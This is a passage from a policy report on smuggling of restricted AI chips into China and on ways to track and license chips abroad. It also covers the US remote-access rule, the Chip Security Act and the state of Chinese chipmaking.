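The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the figure higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be about 1.2 million H100s at 1.25 kilowatts each. SemiAnalysis published its figure almost a year after the end of the period Epoch AI covered, so it may include chips that arrived in 2026.

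### A third of China's stock and 3 percent of the world's

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about a third of the AI computing power in China and about 3 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. At the top of its range, most of China's computing power would be smuggled. Epoch AI's ownership data left out smuggled chips until the end of April 2026. Its earlier count had Chinese companies owning just over 5 percent of the world's stock, and including the median estimate would raise that share to about 9 percent.

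Smuggling on this scale weakens the export controls without defeating them. The five largest American data center companies owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China had acquired about 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories, which gave those five companies a lead of roughly 12 to 1. Counting smuggled chips lowers that ratio to just under 8 to 1 at the median estimate and to about 5 to 1 at the top of the range.

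A safety regime faces a harder test, because a single hidden cluster can break its rules however large everyone else's clusters are. At the efficiency assumed earlier for the 15,000 missing chips, clusters of different sizes would reach the ban in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty (10²⁴ operations) and the old US reporting level (10²⁶) in these times:

| Hidden cluster | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
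|---|---|---|---|
| A typical order that one Chinese seller described | 200 | 58 days | 16 years |
| A large order that one broker arranged | 2,400 | 5 days | 16 months |
| Everything in the Super Micro allegations | 141,000 | 2 hours | 8 days |
| The median estimate of all smuggling | 660,000 | 25 minutes | 42 hours |

The bottom row is unrealistic, because the chips went to many buyers. But the broker's single order would be enough to violate the draft treaty within a week. Smuggling at one hundredth of its present level would still be too much for a treaty with thresholds that low, if the chips stayed hidden. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would give the regime more room for error, because small buyers would take years to reach it and inspectors could concentrate on anyone assembling tens of thousands of chips.

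### Super Micro and the other prosecutions

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian company that builds AI servers. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they arranged for a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use, and that many of the servers then went on to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. The only figure prosecutors give for the servers sent on to China is at least $510 million, which covers just a few weeks in April and May 2025. They also allege that the defendants used false documents and showed auditors non-working replicas of servers that had already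 left.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8 to four conspiracy counts covering export violations, smuggling, fraud against the United States and obstruction of justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) dates the plea agreement to November 12 and says Sun must testify if prosecutors ask.

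The plea establishes Sun's guilt, but it does not prove that $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China, and it proves nothing against Liaw. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Liaw denies the charges. Liaw is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

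A court's eventual findings will also affect the national estimate. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China. If only the $510 million worth did, the simplified sum above falls from 610,000 H100-equivalents to about 370,000.

The same elements recur in five American prosecutions, with 14 defendants, that EconoTimes compared. A company that looks legitimate orders the chips and misstates who will use them. The chips go to a country where delivery is allowed, often in Southeast Asia, and are then shipped onward in altered packaging. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people in Florida. Its *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three defendants who allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips for shipment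 through Thailand. The five cases have so far produced some guilty pleas and judgments, and in one the court excluded key evidence.

Megaspeed, the other large entry in Epoch AI's list, has been under investigation since 2024. US officials and Singaporean police jointly inspected its premises in June 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to it that month, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). The criminal investigation was still open in mid-November 2026.

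Chinese purchasing records show who ends up with some of the chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Yang (2026) reported in November that records showed blacklisted Chinese universities had also obtained Nvidia chips.

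These quantities are tiny compared with the estimates. C4ADS counted only chips that documents mentioned explicitly and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the total. The findings are more useful as evidence about buyers, because the controls were mainly meant to stop institutions with military connections.

### Hardware that never enters the United States

Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner that two features of the trade help smugglers. Most of the chips come from factories outside the United States, so US officers have little chance to spot or stop a diverted shipment. Chip designers also often sell through intermediaries. A chip may pass from a server maker to a distributor and then a reseller before it reaches a user, and it can be diverted at any of these sales.

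Much of the trade goes directly from one Asian country to another. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Some of these machines were presumably for Malaysia's many new data centers, but the export figures don't show which. The foreign direct product rule gives the United States legal authority over such shipments, but investigating one requires Taiwanese export records, help from Malaysian police and the seller's files.

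Export controls can fail even when the goods pass through the country that imposes them. According to the Super Micro indictment, many of the servers were assembled in the United States, and the alleged diversion happened after they left.

The supply chain is concentrated only in its early stages. Many companies handle the chips after that, and Epoch AI notes that all the known diversion cases went through middlemen. A registry's operators could therefore start with a nearly complete list of chips and begin losing track of them at the first resale. The proposed Chip Security Act would require location verification, but whether that can close the gap is a separate question.

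### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in another country. US rules generally allowed this until November 2026, so Epoch AI left it out of its smuggling estimate. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly also leased chips in Southeast Asia.

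Smugglers have moved much less hardware than is available to rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent. Chinese customers must rent far less than that, because customers everywhere rent from the same pool.

A government trying to stay ahead of China has reason to dislike both smuggling chips to Chinese developers and renting them chips in foreign data centers. Renting is much less of a problem for a safety regime, because the chips stay in a known building and the company that runs them can identify the customer and end the service. CNAS has published an argument for renting chips to China instead of selling them. A regime that pushed Chinese developers out of foreign data centers might lose the chance to monitor their work.

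### The rule of November 2026

The US government restricted renting anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on November 16 and put it into force three days later. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users.

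Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count as one. A customer just below the threshold could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days but would need four years to reach 10²⁶.

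The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau considers diversion unusually likely. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the sale. The Bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or blacklisting of the firms involved.

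The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicted that the rule would hurt Chinese companies that train models in Malaysia and Thailand. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled by December 5. SemiAnalysis also thought Chinese developers might move their training home and use foreign data centers only to run finished models, which would increase demand for chips inside China, including smuggled ones.

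The Bureau has few resources for this work. Its whole budget was $191 million in 2025. That year, CNAS calculated that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double the Bureau's annual spending on export control enforcement. The White House asked for $313 million for fiscal year 2026. Congress approved a 23 percent increase, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. That would bring the budget to about $235 million, less than a tenth of what the servers in the Super Micro indictment cost.

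The administration has requested $450 million for the Bureau for fiscal year 2027, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that even this would not be enough, partly because the Bureau's technology is out of date. Licence applications from five more countries will add to its work. The Justice Department, which prosecutes smuggling cases, set up a task force on AI-related crime in November 2026.

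### If the transit countries were willing members

The transit countries have at times chosen to help enforce the controls. Malaysia said in March 2025 that it would tighten its rules after the United States asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). Singapore charged three men over server sales worth $390 million, and its police joined the Megaspeed inspection. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 advanced servers had ended up in China.

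In a global regime, these governments would help routinely, and their own chip supply would depend on keeping good records. Members could also compare customs data as it came in. A $3.2 billion discrepancy between Malaysian exports and Chinese imports could then prompt questions within months, instead of appearing in a research group's analysis after the period ended.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a smuggling ring moves 2,000 H100s per shipment and stops when the authorities trace one. If they trace 5 percent of shipments, the ring will make 20 shipments on average and move 40,000 chips. If cooperation raises the rate to 25 percent, the ring will average four shipments and move 8,000 chips, an 80 percent reduction. Those 8,000 chips in one cluster could still perform 10²⁴ operations in a day and a half. Performing 10²⁶ would take nearly five months, long enough for investigators to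 have some chance of finding them.

Smugglers can also change routes. India, one of the transit points that C4ADS identified, is not among the five countries in the November rule. A regime would need to include more countries than those five, and Washington's approach may make recruitment harder, because a government first treated as a suspect has less reason to trust the system it is asked to join. The five governments received a licence requirement that favors American companies, along with a warning of further penalties. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported that Singapore's ministries responded only that they were studying the details.

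The amount of smuggling also depends on what buyers can get legally. Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the controls, before the US government restricted it in April 2025. Over the next three months, smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of better chips into China, according to the Financial Times. This suggests that smugglers would have fewer customers under a regime that sold chips to every state that passed inspection than they do under the export controls, but would keep their largest market if the regime excluded China.

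China's membership would probably reduce smuggling more than Malaysia's or Singapore's. Dealers in China can advertise controlled chips openly because reselling them breaks no Chinese law. If China agreed to register its chips, its police could ask those dealers where they got their stock and who bought it.

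## Whether chips can be tracked and licensed after they are sold abroad

A regulator could remotely check which country a modern AI chip is in, and Nvidia has announced that it will require some foreign customers to take part in such checks. Remotely switching off a chip that has been diverted to an unauthorized place is much further from practical use. A global regime would also have to decide who runs the system, because Nvidia, which can add these features to most of the world's AI chips, answers to the US government.

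### Following one chip from the factory

A chip might go from a packaging plant in Taiwan to a server maker, then to a distributor in Singapore, and finally to a data center in Johor, Malaysia. To track it, the manufacturer would record its serial number, model and first buyer in a registry. Newer chips also contain a secret cryptographic key. The registry would store the matching public key, which lets anyone confirm that a message came from that chip.

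To maintain a chain of custody, the seller reports each sale and the buyer confirms it. If a distributor in Singapore reports selling a chip to a company in Johor, and the company denies receiving it, investigators start with the distributor. In 2025, CNAS proposed that the US Bureau of Industry and Security use its existing powers to require a notice for every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Such reporting needs no new technology, but a dishonest buyer and seller can still agree on a false report.

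Inspectors can catch some of those false reports by asking at short notice to see a random sample of chips. They need to test the chips as well as read the labels, because prosecutors allege that auditors in the Super Micro case looked at non-working replicas. An inspector can switch on each chip and have it sign a fresh random number with its secret key, which a replica cannot do. This is good evidence only for that day, because the owner could ship the chips out the next morning. Inspectors also need the host country's permission and a travel budget.

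### What a five-millisecond reply proves

Ping-based location verification repeats part of that inspection from a distance. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. The server checks the signature against the registry and measures how long the reply took. The number is new each time, so the owner cannot reuse an old reply.

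Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2.5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within about 500 km of the server. The true distance is probably shorter, because cable detours, routers and the chip's own calculations take up some of that time. An owner can add delay but cannot remove it, so cheating on the timing can only make a chip look farther away. As the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer.

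The 500 km limit assumes that signals travel through fiber. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a private chain of microwave links could extend the distance to about 750 km. A regulator who wanted a strict proof would use the 750 km limit.

Whether a fast reply can rule out smuggling into China depends on the server's distance from the country. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take nearly 20 milliseconds. A 5-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore therefore rules out China. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would not, because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away and a chip in the city of Nanning could easily reply in that time. To rule out China from Hanoi, the reply would have to arrive within about 1.4 milliseconds.

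Honest owners can fail the test too. If a data center is 300 km from the landmark server but the cable between them runs 450 km, the signal needs 4.5 milliseconds for the round trip. Routers and processing add another millisecond, bringing the total to 5.5, and the chip appears to be out of bounds. Building more landmarks closer to the data centers would fix this. Using several landmarks also narrows down the chip's location, since it must be inside the circle around each one.

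Even so, the method can locate a chip only to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. Satellite positioning would be far more precise outdoors, but its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake.

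The reply also proves only that something holding the chip's key is nearby. If a smuggler extracts the key, a cheap computer in Johor can answer while the chip works in Shenzhen. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. The method recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in the paper's small-scale tests. That is promising, but it is little evidence of how the method would perform with millions of chips and an owner trying to defeat it.

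A smuggler may simply leave the chip disconnected. The server that checks the chip's location then gets no reply, as it would if the chip had broken down, the network had failed, or the data center kept its machines offline for security. The regulator learns which chips to look for but not where they are, and the smuggled chip keeps running.

Even a correct location does not show who is using a chip. A developer in Beijing could rent a chip in Johor, and the chip would still pass every location test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls such remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers.

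### CSET's comparison of the methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough comparison of ways to locate chips. It covers five categories of method:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the site
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, by satellite, by the networks a chip connects to, or by ping

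CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that all the others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Video, for example, could fall short because the owner decides what to put in front of the camera.

The researchers then compared the two remaining methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modeling what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The likely reason is that a ping system, once built, can check another thousand chips at very little cost, while inspectors have to travel to every new site. The result suggests that the conclusion does not depend on one favorable assumption, though all the scenarios come from the same model.

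CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* had earlier given a much more optimistic estimate of less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years. The estimates are for different systems, since CSET recommends a central system with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, and inspections cost more than software. Either cost is small compared with the value of the servers in a single large smuggling case.

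The benefits are harder to estimate than the costs. Location checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter. CSET warns that the shortcomings of these systems have had too little attention, though it still thinks the systems would improve enforcement.

Two of CSET's recommendations matter for a wider regime. The first is to make one body responsible for knowing where each chip ought to be, even after several resales, so that responsibility does not lapse when a shell company disappears. The second is to have an independent organization run the landmark servers, because a chip company has a commercial interest in the results. Under CSET's plan, the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security would certify that organization, so China would be unlikely to regard it as independent.

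### Operating licences

A location check can help show where a chip is, but someone still has to act on that information. An operating licence would build enforcement into the chip itself, as in the off-switch design that Ansari describes.

To keep running, the chip would create a request containing its identity and a fresh random number. The issuer would look up the chip in the registry, check that its holder had met the conditions, and sign a code valid for a set time or number of operations. The chip would verify the signature and continue. Once the allowance ran out, it would stop, or slow to a speed too low for training large models, until a new code arrived. The main advantage over a ping is that a smuggled chip would fail even if it were disconnected from the internet.

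Shorter licences limit what thieves can do with stolen chips, but they make lawful data centers depend more on the issuer. At the rate used earlier for hidden clusters, 1,000 H100s perform about 8.6 × 10²² operations a day. If thieves took them just after a 30-day renewal, they could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under 12 days and still have more than two weeks left on the licence. With 7-day licences they would reach only about 6 × 10²³. But every lawful data center would then need a new code each week, and a cyberattack or political dispute that kept the issuer from sending codes for eight days would shut them all down.

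An off-switch also gives the buyer more reason to build its own supply chain. In the earlier example, a cut-off would cost the buyer $400 billion and a substitute would cost $100 billion. At a 20 percent chance of a cut-off, the expected loss was $80 billion, so the buyer did not build. If a cut-off also stopped the chips already delivered, and the damage rose to $600 billion, the expected loss would be $120 billion. The buyer would then build, even though it thought a cut-off no more likely than before.

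### Sharing the key among several states

Governments could reduce that fear by dividing the power to issue licences. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the basic mathematics for this, a way to split a secret so that a minimum number of people must combine their parts to recover it.

In a simplified version, the secret is the number 7, and it is encoded in a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The first government gets the point (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. One government alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers and more complicated curves. If a curve takes three points to determine, three governments must combine their points to recover the secret.

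Later methods, called threshold signatures, never put the key together. Each government signs the licence with its own part of the key, and the partial signatures combine into one that the chip accepts. The governments can also create their parts jointly at the start, so there is never a first holder of the full key who could keep a copy after handing over control.

Mathematics can enforce whatever voting rule the governments choose, but the rules have very different political effects:

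| Who must sign a licence | Who can keep chips running | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | The United States | The United States |
| The United States and China together | Only both together | Either one |
| The United States or China | Either one | Only both together |
| Any three of five governments | Any three | Any three, by refusing |

If both the United States and China must sign each licence, either government can shut down the other's data centers, which is fair but frightening in a crisis. If one signature is enough, neither can punish the other by refusing to sign, since China could always renew the licences for its own chips. A majority vote among five countries could be a compromise, but choosing the five would be difficult. If the United States, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and China held the votes, three allies could shut down every Chinese data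 center that used these chips, which to Beijing would look much like American control.

Companies already use threshold signatures to protect digital money, so the cryptography is well developed. The hardware is still at the research stage, and chips sold without a wired-in public key cannot get one later. A software licence check would work on some older chips, but it would be easier for an owner with physical access to remove.

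| Mechanism | What it provides | How an owner could defeat it | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and chain of custody | The last confirmed holder | False reports by buyer and seller | Needs rules and staff, no new technology |
| Physical inspection | Proof that a chip was present on one day | Moving chips between visits | In use |
| Ping | A maximum distance from a server | Extracting the key, or disconnecting the chip | In early use on newer chips |
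| Operating licence | A way to stop a chip | Breaking the check inside the chip | Research |
| Shared licence key | No single government in control | As above, or collusion among holders | Cryptography in use elsewhere, untried in AI chips |

### One company's software update

Concentration makes location checks much easier to introduce. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the chips already have the hardware they need to communicate, so Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update (a change to a device's basic built-in software). If ten designers shared the market equally, regulators would need ten updates and ten systems of keys, and a smuggler would look for the weakest of them.

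Nvidia has already built most of a system for tracking chips after they are sold. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool estimates location from server data and signal delays. Nvidia called the software "Opt-In" in the title of its announcement. The company would not say at the time whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

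For some customers, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool was voluntary for less than a year. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It verifies the identity and location of products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

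Nvidia has announced the requirement but, as Voltgrid News points out, has so far given no starting date, list of chips or penalty for a company that declines. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors. Even if all of those were Blackwell chips, each worth roughly 2.5 H100s, they would make up little more than 1 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. About half the chips smuggled into China in 2025 were older than Blackwell.

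### The backdoor dispute

The ability to change most of the world's chips with one update makes foreign governments nervous. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risk that its H20 chip had a "backdoor," a hidden way into the device. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips but published no evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials warned Nvidia against adding tracking features.

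Nvidia replied within a week that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). It argued that there is no good backdoor because hackers would find any secret entrance. The argument is sound as engineering, but it also suited Nvidia, which wanted to keep selling to China while Congress discussed tracking its products.

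The US government's actions did not help Nvidia's case abroad. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, confirmed that officials were discussing both software and physical tracking, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*. US authorities had also hidden tracking devices in some shipments of chips, according to BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*, which cites Reuters. Despite that headline, the devices were in the shipments and not in the chips' circuits, but this distinction does little to reassure buyers who wonder whether the US government would hide something in the goods.

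Fleet Intelligence does not contradict Nvidia's reply, because customers install it knowingly and Nvidia presents it as a monitoring tool. But a foreign buyer also has to consider future updates. A company that can add a location check through firmware might be able to add a licence check the same way, and it would have to do so if US law required it. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that mandatory tracking could backfire if the aim was to preserve American supremacy in AI.

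The November requirement applies only to non-US companies, which makes the problem worse. A German cloud company has to let Nvidia verify its chips for an American agency, while an American competitor with the same chips does not. This is a reasonable way to enforce an export control, because the smuggling happens abroad, but it is a poor start for a global regime, which would have to count American chips too.

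### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make location verification, now a company policy, a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would require advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

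*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, describes an earlier US rule that required certain large buyers to show that their chips were still in the intended country, with timed signals as one accepted method. The rule was part of the January 2025 framework that the Trump administration rescinded. The same framework let a firm in a partly restricted country buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. A cluster of that size would reach 10²⁴ operations in a week, so the checks would have missed buyers that a strict treaty would need to cover.

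The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification, "to the maximum extent practicable", of whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The department can choose among several kinds of mechanism, including pings, company statements and site visits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says this choice protects data centers that stay off the internet, and that companies rather than the government would prove where their chips are.

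This flexibility has drawbacks. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, notes that the text asks for "periodic" audits, not random ones. An owner who knows the date of a visit can borrow chips for the day. Rehman also objects that the deadlines are longer than in the 2025 version. If the bill became law in December 2026, the department could wait until December 2027 to impose the requirement, which would cover chips already abroad only if someone transferred them again.

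Supporters of the Chip Security Act have overstated its protection against kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids them. But the clause it quotes, from an earlier text of the bill, only prevents the law from being read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area.) Nvidia could still add a kill switch and a later Congress could require one, so the clause would reassure foreign buyers less than a ban would.

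The chip industry has mainly argued that the technology is not ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Hoefer had already argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that the plan was not viable and risked doing more harm than good.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia took a different view in private. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview in which Foster recalls the reaction of Nvidia's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it. Foster has an obvious interest in the story, but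 his account is easy to believe because Fleet Intelligence already does much of what the bill would require.

The two statements may not conflict. Nvidia's engineers can surely make a chip report its location when the customer cooperates, but nobody has shown at scale that the report would stay reliable if a well-funded smuggler had the chip and tampered with it. The association's objection has some force against a law that requires that level of security, but very little against the committee's version, which requires techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect.

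By December 5, 2026, the bill was close to passage but not yet law. In July, congressional leaders moved to add it, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on December 3. Congress expected the final text within days.

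The measures packaged with the location-check bill will affect how China interprets it. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Beijing had already denounced the three measures together as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A location check could in principle reassure a supplier enough to sell, but this package combines it with a ban, so China gets no chips in return for accepting it.

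### A check that both sides can run

Of all these mechanisms, the ping is the easiest for rivals to share. Each government can use the response time and the speed of light to calculate how far the chip could be from a server, and can check the chip's signature using only the public key. China and the United States could each put a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur, send their own random numbers to the same chip in Johor and compare the answers, so neither would have to rely on the other's report. They could do the same in Virginia and Guizhou if they let each other, or an international body, place servers there.

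The host country would worry that the chip was sending out more than its identity. It could put a filter between the data center and the landmark that lets through only the short signed replies. The filter would delay the replies slightly, which would make the chip look farther away, so a dishonest host could not use it to make a distant chip look close. The supplier would worry about stolen keys, and would want inspectors from both sides to open a random sample of machines and test the chips inside.

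| | Run by the United States | Run jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Held by US companies or a US agency | Identical copies held by both sides |
| Landmark servers | Chosen by Nvidia or certified in Washington | Each side runs its own or accepts a neutral operator |
| Chips covered | Exported American chips | Chips in every member state, including the United States and China |
| What the host can verify | What the company and the US government disclose | The software, the messages sent and a sample of chips |
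| Main weakness | Buyers avoid it or look for other suppliers | Needs agreement on access to sensitive sites |

Under a joint system, both governments would have to renounce trackers hidden in shipments, or at least keep them out of anything they asked the other to trust, because these trackers depend on secrecy. Each government would also see roughly how much compute the other had and where, which generals on both sides would dislike. Timed replies would ease this concern slightly, because they can confirm that a chip is in a permitted region without revealing its exact location.

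Operating licences are much harder to make acceptable to a host than location checks are. Inspection cannot rule out a hidden function in a processor with some 200 billion transistors, but a filter can at least limit what a location check sends out. A filter cannot protect the host if a licence fails to arrive. Two governments that distrusted each other could therefore agree to verify the location of chips years before either would let the other help decide whether the chips run.

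## Whether restrictions speed up a separate Chinese supply chain

China already designs and makes its own AI chips, but in small numbers and mostly with Dutch machines. It will probably need until the 2030s to replace those machines. US export controls have limited what Chinese fabs can produce today, which prolongs the period in which a global regime could rely on suppliers outside China. But the controls have also given Chinese toolmakers customers they lacked before, which shortens that period.

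### Chips, fabs and memory

News about Chinese chipmaking often mixes up three stages. The first is a prototype, which shows that a chipmaking machine can work at all. The second is the first delivery to a fab, where engineers learn whether the machine works all day. The third is production at scale, and the number of chips outside a safety regime doesn't change much until then.

Chinese AI chips have reached the third stage, on a modest scale. Huawei leads in design and SMIC in manufacturing. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Its main model then, the Ascend 910C, had about four fifths of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so Kessler's ceiling equaled about 160,000 H100s. Kessler had an interest in making the controls look effective, and some outside estimates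 were higher. Epoch AI counted about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production combined, which gives a looser upper limit on domestic production.

SMIC's most advanced production is at 7 nm, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. TSMC began making 7 nm chips in 2018 and now makes them at 2 nm. SMIC has tried to reach 5 nm but apparently gets too few working chips from each wafer.

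SMIC prints these chips with immersion DUV machines from ASML, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. One exposure can print features of the 28 nm class. For anything finer, a fab uses multipatterning, exposing the same layer several times with a slightly different pattern each time. Every extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. If a chip has 20 critical layers and each exposure succeeds 99.5 percent of the time, single exposures leave 90 percent of the chips working (0.995²⁰), while four exposures per layer leave 67 percent (0.995⁸⁰) and take four times as much machine time. SMIC can therefore make good chips, but it needs more machines and more wafers than TSMC to make the same number.

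High-bandwidth memory is a weaker step in the Chinese supply chain. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron take nearly all the revenue in Counterpoint Research's figures, so no Chinese company yet has a visible share. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in 2016, is the main Chinese candidate to join them. If an AI chip needs six memory stacks, a country with 600,000 stacks can finish only 100,000 chips, however many processors its fabs make.

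### Five DUV machines against ASML's 130

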